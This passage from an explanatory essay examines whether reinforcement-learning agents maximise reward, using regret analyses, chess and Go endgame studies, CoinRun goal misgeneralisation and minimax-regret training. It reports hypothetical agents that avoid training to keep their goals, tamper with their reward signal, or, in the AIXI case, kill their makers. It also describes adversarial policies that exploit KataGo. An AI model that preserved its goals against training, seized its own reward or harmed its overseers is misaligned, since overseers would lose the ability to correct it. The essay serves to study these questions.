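Byrnes also described how incomplete exploration could make a goal permanent. In the first examples an agent meets, completing the task and earning reward go together, so it could come to want either or both. If it comes to want to complete the task and later becomes able to understand its own training, it may avoid the experiences that would change what it wants. He didn't think anyone would design an agent to explore perfectly, since that would include dropping an anvil on its own head. Richard Ngo agreed, and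 added that an agent could settle on goals other than reward before training converges even if it never avoids anything on purpose. He asked why optimal policies should be the most important case.

The size of the regret cannot settle this disagreement. Suppose raters misjudge one answer in a hundred, and a policy that aims at the task loses all the reward on those answers. Its regret is 0.01 per answer, while a policy that predicts the raters perfectly has a regret of 0. Both approximately maximise reward by any ordinary standard, but Turner expects the first and Christiano the second.

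### Whether policies are optimal where they were trained

In another online discussion, a participant defended a modest version of the usual view. They argued that a trained agent need not maximise reward everywhere, but definitely behaves as a reward maximiser in the training situations it has already seen, because stochastic gradient descent selects for that behaviour. They added that test situations are usually similar to training ones. The participant mentioned CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin lay at the far right during training, so an agent that always ran right also got the coin.

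Turner rejected this too, arguing that reinforcement learning constantly produces agents that fall short of the maximum in their own training environments. DQN, an early program that learned to play Atari video games, still died in them. He doubted that AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, plays perfect chess. Finally, he imagined a glitch in the computer game StarCraft that gave AlphaStar, a program that plays it, a million points for a sequence of 300 precise actions. He argued that training would not lead AlphaStar to the glitch in any realistic time, because the program is updated only on events that occur during training.

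The word "approximately" can cover shortfalls such as occasional deaths and imperfect chess. If a game program earns 95% of the points that the best player could, it is reasonable to say that it approximately maximises them. The glitch is different because the missing million could be thousands of times what the program earns, even though the program may never have tried anything that scores better. With only two options for each of the 300 actions, a player choosing at random would find the sequence about once in $2\times10^{90}$ attempts.

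Turner added that even unlimited training might not find the glitch, because a program tends to settle into strategies that already work and try fewer new ones. For example, suppose the chance of finding a particular reward is 1 in 1,048,576 in the first episode and falls by 0.1% with each episode. Over endless training the chances add up to $1000/1{,}048{,}576$, so the program's chance of ever finding the reward is below 0.1%.

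He conceded that trained networks would tend to earn more reward than networks with random parameters, but thought this too weak to predict much. Elsewhere in the discussion he compared arguments from selection to the reasoning of a gunsmith who knows nothing about biology. A wolf with a sniper rifle would be much fitter than other wolves, so the gunsmith expects wolves to evolve rifles, but no series of mutations leads to one. Regret computed against all conceivable policies likewise compares the trained policy with some that no available sequence of training updates would produce.

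### The large-state-space objection in steps

The large-state-space objection is that trained policies are not even near-optimal, which is a stronger claim than Turner's point about convergence theorems.

1. Training visits only a tiny share of the states.
2. Where training has not tried the available actions, nothing guarantees that the policy chooses a good one.
3. So the policy chooses badly in most states.
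4. A policy that chooses badly in most states has a large regret.
5. A policy with a large regret is not an approximate reward maximiser.

The premise that training visits few states is hard to dispute for large problems. The weak points are the step from "nothing guarantees that the policy chooses well" to "the policy chooses badly", and the claim that bad choices in most states imply a large regret.

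The objection is strongest for worst-case regret, because a single bad state is enough to support it. Even here, the lack of a guarantee does not prove that the policy errs. In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Oliver Sourbut noted that this kind of training cannot reinforce an action that the agent has never tried, except as a side effect of generalisation. That exception matters a great deal for a neural network. If the rewarded move in the 20-move tree were always "left", a network could learn this from the 20 states on the best path and then choose correctly in all 1,048,575. The sparse-sampling planner of Kearns and colleagues also acts well in unvisited states if it has a simulator.

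The strength of the objection as a claim about the worst case therefore depends on how regular the environment is. In the original tree, the rewarded moves follow no pattern. A policy that had learned only the best path and guessed everywhere else would have to guess right in 1,048,555 states to be optimal in every state, which has a probability of less than 1 in $10^{315{,}000}$. The objection is nearly a proof for such an environment, but it is much weaker for one with regularities that a network can learn, and most environments that people care about have some.

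A policy can choose badly in most states and still have low start-state regret and own-visitation regret, because both depend only on the one-step gaps along the policy's own path. Both were 0 for the policy that was right only on the best path of the tree.

The same policy had a training-distribution regret of 0.043 because 10% of its training data came from random play. If the tree had a billion states and 10% of the data still came from random play, the average regret would hardly change.

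### A prize that training never finds

One version of the objection still holds under the averaged measures, but it no longer depends on the number of states. Suppose a single reward in the tree is changed, so that in one of the states before the last move, the rewarded move pays 100 instead of 1/20. The only way to reach that state starts with the wrong first move. No training episode has ever collected the 100, so the policy still follows the old best path, earns 1, and chooses wrongly in every state off that path.

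The best possible return from the start is now at least 100, so start-state regret is at least 99. The prize can't be reached from the other 19 states on the old best path, so the policy's regret there is still 0. Own-visitation regret is therefore at least $99/20=4.95$. Both regrets were 0 before the change, which altered neither the policy nor anything it had encountered.

Training-distribution regret rises from 0.043 to about 5.5. Most of this comes from the state where every training episode began, and the rest from states that random episodes passed through while the prize was still available. So a policy can be far from optimal in the states it trained on, because the regret in a state depends on everything that could happen afterwards.

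The prize is the largest reward in the game, but it raises the unweighted average over all 1,048,575 states from 0.100 to at most 0.102, because it increases the best possible return in only 20 of them.

The policy still does as well as any policy whose moves all appear in the training records. None of these policies collects the prize, and none earns more than 1 from the start.

| States that count | All policies, no prize | All policies, with prize | Recorded policies, with prize |
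|---|---|---|---|
| Start state | 0 | 99 or more | 0 |
| The policy's own visits | 0 | 4.95 or more | 0 |
| Training states | 0.043 | about 5.5 | at most 0.043 |
| Worst state | 0.95 | 100 or more | at most 0.95 |

The worst state in the last column is the worst recorded state, because there is nothing to compare the policy with in unrecorded states. The policy chooses wrongly in the recorded states off the best path, so its regret there is above 0 even by the modest standard.

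Without the prize, the claim "this policy approximately maximises reward" is therefore true if regret is measured from the start state or over the policy's own visits, and false if it is measured at the worst state. With the prize, the claim is false on all four measures when the policy is compared with the best of all policies. When the policy is compared only with the recorded policies, the claim is still true for the start state and for the policy's own visits. If a prize is undiscovered, a policy can be "on-distribution optimal" only by this more modest standard.

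An agent can miss a prize even in a small state space. If it always pulls a lever that gives a reward of 1 and never tries the only other lever, which gives 100, its regret is also 99. A larger state space makes a prize easier to miss. A player who moves at random finds the prize once in 1,048,576 episodes on average, so 100,000 random episodes miss it with a probability of 91%. A 95% chance of finding it requires about 3.1 million episodes.

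A good policy with a little added randomness can be much less likely to reach the prize than a purely random one. Suppose the trained policy reverses each move with probability 1%. To reach the prize, it must reverse the first move and perhaps nine of the other 19, and make the remaining ten as usual, which has a probability of about $10^{-20}$ per episode. The policy's data therefore come almost entirely from the paths it already favours, and the rest of the tree is almost never visited.

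No calculation on the training records could reveal the problem, because a learner in the tree without the prize would collect the same records and end up with the same policy, which would be optimal there from the starting state.

If the designers know that no episode's return can exceed some amount $B$, they know that start-state regret is at most $B$ minus the policy's average return. In the original tree $B$ is 1, so they can tell that a policy with an average return of 1 is optimal from the start state without checking any other state. Likewise, if a win counts as 1 and anything else as 0, a program that wins 95% of its games has a start-state regret of at most 0.05 against those opponents, however many states the game has. The bound fails if the program can actually receive more than $B$, for example through a glitch that gives a million points when the designers intended a maximum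 of 1.

### Earning reward and wanting it

State regret depends only on what a policy does and what follows, not on why the policy does it. Two robots that both put all the rubbish in the bin have the same regret, even if one wants a clean room and the other wants its trainer to press the button. Their behaviour differs only in states where the two aims conflict, such as when somebody leaves the button within reach. If no such state came up in training, low regret over the training states is equally good evidence for either aim.

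Turner's definition of a reward optimiser concerns exactly these states. If the reward function rewards pressing the button regardless of what happens to the rubbish, a reward optimiser has little regret in the states where pressing the button conflicts with cleaning the room, while the robot whose goal is a clean room has large regret there. Turner's prediction that most agents will not be reward optimisers therefore implies large regret in a few unusual states, but is compatible with almost no regret in all the others.

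Wanting reward does not guarantee low regret either. A beginner at chess may want nothing more than to win and lose every game.

Turner gave an example in the discussion with Christiano that shows agents can have the same large regret for different reasons. Throughout training, an agent has earned a reward of 1 for reaching raspberries. It now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the agent understands its training, it can foresee that eating the blueberry would teach it to seek blueberries and neglect raspberries, so it may stay out of the maze. Its regret would then be 99, the same as if it had not known the blueberry existed.

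People also disagree about whether "reward" means the mathematical function that the designers wrote or the number that reaches the learning algorithm. A robot that puts all the rubbish away has no regret measured by a function that gives reward for rubbish in the bin. But if tampering could increase the number reaching the algorithm from 1 to 1,000, the same robot has a regret of 999 measured by that number.

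*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* weakens Turner's claim to the more cautious one that running a policy trained by current methods "does not necessarily result" in a system that acts to maximise the reward function. This version is easier to defend because one counterexample establishes it, and it is compatible with many policies maximising the function. A commenter doubted that the restatement was simply a narrower version of Turner's view and distinguished several claims that people might be making. One is that a system will not maximise something like its original reward function, and another is that it will not maximise the number it receives. "Maximise" may mean that the system seeks reward as a goal or only that it behaves as if it did. The claim may also cover only current systems or systems of any capability.

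The post argues that people who design learning algorithms are trying to maximise reward, within limits on computing power and data. They change methods that score badly, and this pressure should reduce start-state regret on the tasks they test. Turner replied that he had considered this pressure and believed it was probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward.

Ngo suggested separating the aim of the learning algorithm from the aim of the policy it produces, and expected that most reinforcement learning researchers would give sensible answers if asked about each. Turner was less sure. He described an alignment workshop at which Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, presented reinforcement learning as a method that produces reward maximisers and was incredulous when Turner disagreed. A commenter wondered whether Bengio had meant only that training searches for a policy with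 high reward. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio had been talking about trained policies in situations outside their training, where low regret during training does not show whether a policy maximises reward.

### Agents that plan

In September 2023 Turner added a note to *Reward is not the optimization target* saying that the post concerns "model-free" policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. A model-free method adjusts the policy directly from the rewards of past episodes. A model-based agent also learns to predict the results of its actions and can use these predictions to plan. An agent that plans for the highest predicted reward can pursue a reward it has never received.

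The extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that would need unlimited computing power. It considers every environment a computer program could describe and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. Turner agreed that AIXI is a reward maximiser by construction, and said it would kill its makers and then stimulate its own reward signal forever, unless they gave it something like a constant reward. He did not think this mattered in practice, because he knew of no real training method that approaches AIXI as it improves. He called AIXI and other agents with built-in planning the known exceptions to his argument in an exchange with Evan Hubinger in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, and predicted that such agents would not lead to human-level AI.

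Jacob Cannell thought the exception mattered more than this. He was willing to bet that EfficientZero, a program that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, would go for the blueberry. He argued that an agent that can foresee how eating the blueberry would change it must already be able to predict the reward, so it would be bizarre for it to plan around the change and ignore the reward. Turner answered that people recognised that vices grow with indulgence, and avoided them, long before they knew that brains contain reward circuits.

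Another participant defended Turner's example differently. A planner cannot search to the end of a long game, so it uses a learned estimate of value to judge the positions where its search stops. If that estimate is wrong about reward, the planner pursues the estimate instead of reward. Cannell accepted that this could happen but denied that it usually does, arguing that otherwise programs like EfficientZero would not work.

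*When is reward ever the optimization target* raises a more basic objection to Turner's note, which is that the training method does not determine what kind of agent comes out. A model-free method can train a network that plans internally, and a model-based method can produce an agent that does not optimise reward. The result depends on the environment, the amount of data and computation, and how close training comes to convergence. This objection makes it unclear which agents Turner's argument covers, but it does not show that a network trained by a model-free method will plan for reward.

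Planning also has limits. In the tree with the prize, a planner with an exact simulator can try every sequence of moves with 2,097,150 calls, which takes a computer little time, so it is certain to find the prize of 100. If the prize lay behind 300 moves instead of 20, no computer could finish the search, as the lower bound of Kearns and colleagues implies.

If a planner has to learn its model from the training records, the model has no basis for predicting the reward of 100 in the one state that gives it, because the records contain no reward above 1/20 for any move. The planner would calculate that the old best path is still the best, follow it, and have the same start-state regret of at least 99 as the policy that never planned. It would do better only if its model correctly predicted a reward that nobody had observed.

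## Game and maze agents tested outside the states they usually meet

A learner usually cannot compute its own regret because it does not know the optimal values. But researchers have computed these values exactly for some games, so they can compare a trained program with perfect play position by position. Where this is impossible, they can still put a trained agent in unfamiliar states and record how much reward it loses there.

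### Solved games

*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three levels of solving a game. At the weakest level, people know the result of perfect play but not how to achieve it. Hex on a large board is an example, since the first player can force a win but nobody knows how. A game is weakly solved if people also know a strategy that achieves this result from the start of the game. It is strongly solved if they have computed the result for every position that can arise. A player with a strong solution can find a best move in any position by looking up the result of each move.

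In the 20-move tree, the policy that was right only on the best path is a weak solution, whereas a strong solution would be right in all 1,048,575 states.

Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers, a game with about $5\times10^{20}$ positions, showing that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Working backwards from the end of the game, they computed the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, about one in 13 million of the total. They then searched forwards from the starting position, through roughly $10^{14}$ positions, until the lines needed for the proof ended in this database. A proof can skip most of the game because it needs only one good reply to each move by the opponent and can ignore positions reached only through other replies.

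The resulting program gets at least a draw against any opponent with either colour, although its makers examined less than a millionth of all positions. So the objection that the state space is too large fails for checkers, if the program only has to get the result that perfect play guarantees from the starting position. The guarantee does not extend to most other positions, and Schaeffer and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would soon solve checkers strongly, which means finding the result of perfect play from every position.

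Even from the start of the game, the guarantee does not ensure zero regret against every opponent, because the opponent is part of the environment and affects the best achievable return. Suppose a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Against a perfect opponent, nobody can average more than 0.5, so the program has no regret. But if the opponent makes a losing mistake, the proof does not necessarily include a way to win, and a program that went on to draw would have a regret of 0.5 against that opponent.

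### Leela Chess Zero and perfect endgames

Nobody has solved chess, which has between $10^{40}$ and $10^{50}$ positions, but endgame tablebases provide strong solutions for positions with up to seven pieces. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used these tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the likely result of a position, and a tree search can use both outputs to look ahead.

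Haque and colleagues tested nine kinds of endgame with three or four pieces, counting mirror images as one position and leaving out positions where no move could affect the result. That left 20.7 million positions. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, but not if it only delayed a win. They compared a strong network from 2021 with a weak one trained for only 60 updates from a random start. The totals below are sums of their counts for the nine endgames.

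| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 search steps per move |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,062,448 (10.0%) | 171,949 (0.83%) |
| Strong | 47,586 (0.23%) | 714 (0.0035%) |

These figures weight every position equally, including positions that good players would rarely reach. The strong network with search still made a mistake in only one position in 29,000, and it made none in three-piece endgames. The large-state-space objection would suggest worse results.

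It is less clear how much of this success is generalisation, because Haque and colleagues did not count how often each kind of position came up in training. They left that for future work. They did find that in queen against rook endgames, the network without search made more mistakes when few positions were the same distance from checkmate. This suggests that it learns common types of position better than rare ones.

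If a draw counts as half a win, each mistake is a one-step gap of 0.5 or 1, so the average gap of the strong network with search is at most 0.000035. But some mistakes remain, so its largest gap is at least 0.5, and therefore so is its worst-case regret.

Search removed most mistakes but occasionally introduced one. In one position, the network alone chose a winning pawn move, but searches of up to 1,600 steps chose a king move that only draws. The search settled on the winning move after about 2,700 steps. In another, the network chose a drawing move, and so did the search until it had run for about 12,000 steps. Both mistakes came from a wrong estimate of how good the resulting positions were, which the search had to look further ahead to overcome.

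Endgames with more pieces were harder. Haque's master's thesis (2021), also titled *On the Road to Perfection?*, extended the study to five pieces. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) reports that some of these endgames were far too hard for even the strongest network with a deep search. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) tested a 1% sample of positions from six five-piece endgames, along with many endgames with fewer pieces. Without search, Leela made mistakes in 1.3% of the won positions and 1.1% of the drawn ones. With king, bishop and knight against king and pawn, it made mistakes about 3.5% of the time.

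In the same study, the network of Stockfish, another leading chess program, made 2,388 mistakes in about 932,000 won positions with a queen and rook against a single pawn. The pawn was under attack in 87% of these mistakes, and human players rarely miss the chance to take the last pawn. A low average may therefore hide failures in states that look easy to a person.

When Romein and Bal solved the board game Awari two decades ago, they found that two top programs thought to be almost perfect chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases. For current methods, *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) calls play superhuman if the program beats people or strong rival programs, and perfect if it chooses an optimal move from every legal state. It uses Connect Four and Chomp as tests because an exact solver can evaluate play in both games.

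Go is far too large to solve, but a computer can exactly solve late endgames in which safe stones divide the board into small independent areas. Husna and Müller tested KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, on 22 published problems of this kind. Its strong network solved 58% of them without search and 74% when it searched 100 positions per move. Beyond a certain point, more search made the results worse. On one problem, KataGo still preferred a losing move after searching more than 200,000 positions.

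KataGo also played against the exact solver from winning positions, searching 500 positions per move. It kept the win in 90.8% of the games in one set and in all games in an easier set. These problems are artificial and seldom arise in games against ordinary opponents.

### An opponent that chooses the states

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, and it won almost every game. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but could not read or change its parameters. It learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving up to the strongest network of the time.

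The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games.

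So Wang and colleagues trained another adversary against the patched KataGo. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues tested it against KataGo with different amounts of search.

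| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| None (with the passing rule) | 100% of 1,048 |
| 4,096 (with the passing rule) | 95.7% of 1,052 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% of 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% of 50 |

More search reduced KataGo's losses but was not a practical defence. The team estimates that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on good home hardware.

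Most amateurs beat the adversary at Go. One member of the team, an expert player, learned the ring strategy from its games and used it without a computer to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The player won one game after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. Other people later used the strategy against several other strong Go programs.

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, KataGo's start-state regret against professionals is close to 0, because it wins almost every game. Against the adversary, KataGo averaged only 0.027 per game when searching 4,096 positions per move. A player who always beat the adversary would average 1, so KataGo's start-state regret against this opponent is about 0.97, even though its policy hasn't changed.

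### Regret depends on the environment as well as the policy

To describe this, the notation for the visitation distribution needs the environment $E$ as well as the policy. Own-visitation regret is then

$$R_{\text{own}}(\pi,E)=\sum_s d^\pi_E(s)\,\Delta_E(s).$$

In a game, $E$ includes the opponent's way of playing. A new opponent changes how often the policy visits each state and may also change the regret in that state, because some opponents are easier to beat.

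Always comparing KataGo's moves with the best result against a perfect opponent holds the second part fixed. By that measure, the blunders in ring-shaped positions were just as bad before anyone trained the adversary. They contributed almost nothing to own-visitation regret because KataGo hardly ever entered such positions when it played itself or ordinary opponents. The adversary leads it there in nearly every game. So reporting a policy's own-visitation regret makes little sense without naming the environment. A coverage ratio would not have helped predict this, because computing it requires knowing which states the new opponent will bring about.

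Worst-case regret does not have this problem, but it is too broad to be much use here. Wang and colleagues point out that Go has about $10^{172}$ possible states and perfect play is out of reach, so KataGo was certain to have weaknesses somewhere. They found that an opponent playing by the normal rules can lead KataGo from an empty board to a losing blunder almost every time, although they had expected training to have already removed any weakness that was easy to find.

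Game theorists measure this with exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent earns against a program than against perfect play. Two perfect players who swapped colours would each win half of their games. A program that loses 97.3% of its games to an adversary, with each playing both colours equally often, therefore has an exploitability of at least 0.47, and possibly more, since a better adversary might exist. Exploitability takes every possible opponent into account, but only the states that an opponent can bring about from the start of the game. For example, the checkers program has an exploitability of 0 even though its makers never examined most positions.

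Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Like the convergence theorem for Q-learning, this result did not show how close a real program had come.

More recent studies have found similar gaps in other games. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), a policy earned a reward of 240 when it played with a copy of itself in a version of the two-player game STORM where the players cannot see each other, but 4.6 with an adversarial partner. The partner exploited the policy's reliance on the two players always moving around each other clockwise, rather than simply sabotaging the game.

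*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) tested agents for a card game, *Legends of Code and Magic*. Agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained to exploit it. The study measured this only once for each defence, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Like the Go results, though, it supports the conclusion that win rates against familiar opponents are a poor guide to performance against a worst-case opponent.

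### Three attempts to defend KataGo

The simplest remedy is to add the missing states to the training data. KataGo's developer did this in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. This worked against the existing adversary, which won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023 that searched only 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against that network, even when the network searched 4,096 positions per move.

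Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly.

1. They attacked newer versions of KataGo, from December 2023 and May 2024, which had trained on ring positions for more than twice as long.
2. They alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, which played in 18% of its training games, and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.
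3. They replaced the type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and might therefore miss large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

| Defended program | Attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Games won by the attacker |
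|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 KataGo | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 KataGo | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 KataGo | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
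| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot capture back because of the rule against repeating a position. The attack took 6% as much computation as training the version of KataGo it beat.

The defences helped to some extent. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries, and the separately trained adversary rarely won once KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. But the last adversary of the nine rounds, using about a quarter of the computation spent on the defender, still won 42% of its games when KataGo searched much more deeply. The vision transformer lost a few games even to the original adversary, which had never trained against it, so convolutional networks can't be the sole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program only meets an opponent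 that makes the same misjudgements.

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, differing in its size, its position and the stones inside it. A person who understood one could defend against the others with no extra effort, but KataGo learned to handle the variations in its training data without learning what they had in common. In the 20-move tree, 190 extra states were enough to protect a policy against occasional disturbances because those disturbances always led to the same few states, whereas an opponent that adapts can keep finding new ones.

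Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. They therefore suggest looking for faster ways to generate attacks, so that a program can train against many more of them. They also suggest updating the defender while its opponents are learning. That would be reasonable in Go, where a lost game does no lasting harm, but not in a high-stakes setting where the first loss may be irreversible.

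### CoinRun

KataGo loses because it plays badly in unfamiliar positions. An agent can also keep all its skill in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, the platform game mentioned in the dispute over Turner's essay.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun. The agent starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a coin at the far right. It dies if it hits an obstacle, and only the coin gives a reward. A computer generates the levels, so an agent can train on an unlimited number of them. According to the paper, existing algorithms could learn a near-optimal policy for "all" CoinRun levels, given enough training levels and enough training time. Here "all" meant every level the generator could produce, and each of those had the coin at the far right.

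In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels with the coin next to the wall at the right-hand end, and tested them on levels with the coin at a random place they could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they often missed the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent behaves competently as if it had a different goal from the intended one.

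An agent running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so as a baseline the researchers made the coin invisible and measured how often agents still touched it. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, so they did not ignore it completely.

*CoinRun* (2023) reports a repetition of the experiment in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference of 3.63 percentage points might only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. If the coin is worth 1 and a perfect player could always reach it, the trained agent's start-state regret in the test levels was about 0.41.

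Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels was enough to prevent the problem. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and spread the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level. Their agent then went for coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one in training. It had about as many unvisited states as the agent that failed. It succeeded because, in some of its training levels, running to the end was not the same as getting the coin.

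### Training for minimax regret

With CoinRun, the designers knew which levels to add. In a more complicated environment they may not, so one approach is to have a program search for them. Ordinary training on varied levels, called domain randomisation, draws each level from a fixed distribution and maximises the average return. Training for minimax regret instead tries to make the regret as small as possible in the worst level. If $\theta$ is a level and the values are taken from its start, the goal is

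$$\min_\pi\;\max_\theta\;\bigl[V^*(\theta)-V^\pi(\theta)\bigr].$$

An adversary that picks levels to minimise the agent's reward could choose a maze with no way out, where every policy earns 0 and the agent has nothing to learn. Regret in such a maze is also 0, so choosing it does not help an adversary that maximises regret.

The difficulty is that $V^*(\theta)$ is unknown. In 2020 Dennis and colleagues proposed a method called PAIRED, which estimates it with a second agent.

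1. An adversary designs a level.
2. The agent in training and the second agent both play it.
3. The second agent's return minus the first agent's return serves as an estimate of regret.
4. The adversary learns to increase this difference, while each agent learns to increase its own return.

If both agents fail in a level or both solve it, the estimated regret is 0. The adversary gains most from levels that the second agent can solve and the first cannot, so it tends to make levels that are possible but that the first agent has not mastered. The estimate is wrong if the level has a solution that neither agent finds.

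Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, asked whether such training also prevents goal misgeneralisation. Their example is a mouse in a maze whose cheese is usually in the top-left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and a proxy goal is to reach the corner. When the cheese is in the corner, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so only levels with the cheese elsewhere can distinguish the two goals, and they usually do.

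Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels distinguish the goals. A mouse that pursues the proxy has a regret of at most 1 in those levels and none in the others, so its average regret is at most $\alpha$. If training only guarantees an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$, and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, this mouse meets the guarantee. Now suppose that a share $\beta$ of the levels met after training distinguish the goals, and that in each of them some policy that is optimal for the proxy has a regret above $C$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy that meets the training guarantee can then have an average regret above $\beta C$. With $\alpha=\varepsilon=0.01$, $\beta=1$ and $C=0.9$, a policy with an average regret of at most 0.01 in training can have one above 0.9 in use.

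This theorem shows only that such a policy is compatible with good average performance. It does not predict that training will produce it.

The second theorem concerns minimax regret. It assumes that the policy can see which level it is in, so some policy can play every level optimally, with a maximum regret of 0. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and so on average under any distribution of these levels. The bound contains no coverage ratio. If the policy sees only part of the level, some regret may be unavoidable, and the bound has to allow for it.

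The maximum here is over levels, not states. If the 20-move tree were the only level, the policy that chooses correctly only on the best path would have a minimax regret of 0, even though its worst-case regret over states is 0.95. The two measures are the same only if the adversary can also start an episode in any state.

### Results in mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three maze tasks. In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Typical training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so the mouse does best by collecting every key. The test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that keeps collecting keys wastes time.

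The experiments varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested each trained policy on distinguishing levels. They compared domain randomisation with two methods that use an adversary. The simpler one, a form of prioritised level replay, draws random levels, estimates the policy's regret in each and keeps those with the highest regret for further training. ACCEL does the same but also makes random changes to the levels it has kept.

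They estimated regret in two ways. One subtracts the policy's current average return from the highest return it has ever achieved in that level. The other subtracts it from the best possible return, which a graph algorithm can compute exactly in a small maze but not in most real tasks.

With domain randomisation, the mouse pursued the proxy goal in the first and third tasks unless about 10% of the training levels distinguished the goals. In the second task, 1% was enough. The methods with an adversary usually needed fewer distinguishing levels, and in the first task 1% was enough for all of them. In most cases they presented the mouse with these levels far more often than chance, because the mouse had high regret on them. ACCEL with exact regret kept the mouse from pursuing the proxy goal in all three tasks even when only one training level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

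The methods failed when distinguishing levels were too rare for the adversary to find enough of them to use. Each of the other combinations of method and estimate also had a threshold below which the mouse went back to pursuing the proxy.

The other failure came from the estimate of regret. In the task with keys and chests, ACCEL with the estimate based on past returns did worse than domain randomisation. Suppose the best possible return in a level is 3, but the mouse has never earned more than 1 there and still earns 1. The estimate is then $1-1=0$, the true regret is 2, and the adversary drops a level it should have kept. Levels with few chests are especially prone to this error, because the mouse rarely does well in them by chance. In effect, this estimate compares the policy with the best result so far instead of with the best of all policies. It would also have been zero in the tree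 where no training episode had found the prize of 100.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that more capable AI systems will also make better adversaries, so that this kind of training improves as the need for it grows. Go gives a reason for caution, because the nine rounds of attack and defence were also an attempt to minimise losses against the worst opponent, and the defended program still lost to an adversary that had far less training. The theorem applies to a policy that is already close to the minimax optimum and does not establish how much training it takes to get there. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one way to widen the search, a method called MAESTRO that chooses the environment and the other player together, because an opponent may be dangerous only in certain environments.

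The guarantee covers only the environments that the adversary can produce. In the main maze experiments, ACCEL's changes never turned an ordinary level into one that distinguished the goals, so the mouse learned the proxy goal when none of the original training levels distinguished them. In a further experiment, where changes could move the cheese away from the corner, ACCEL could prevent the mouse from learning the proxy goal even when training started without distinguishing levels. Similarly, an adversary that could only rearrange the obstacles in CoinRun would never put a coin in the middle of a level, so a policy with no regret on any level the adversary could build might still run past a coin placed there.

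The reward must also be right in the levels that the adversary finds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is, but they note that designers often specify rewards badly for unusual situations. If the reward function itself rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, the adversary would find no regret in a mouse that went there and ignored the cheese.

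## 2024 to 2026: language models trained by reinforcement learning

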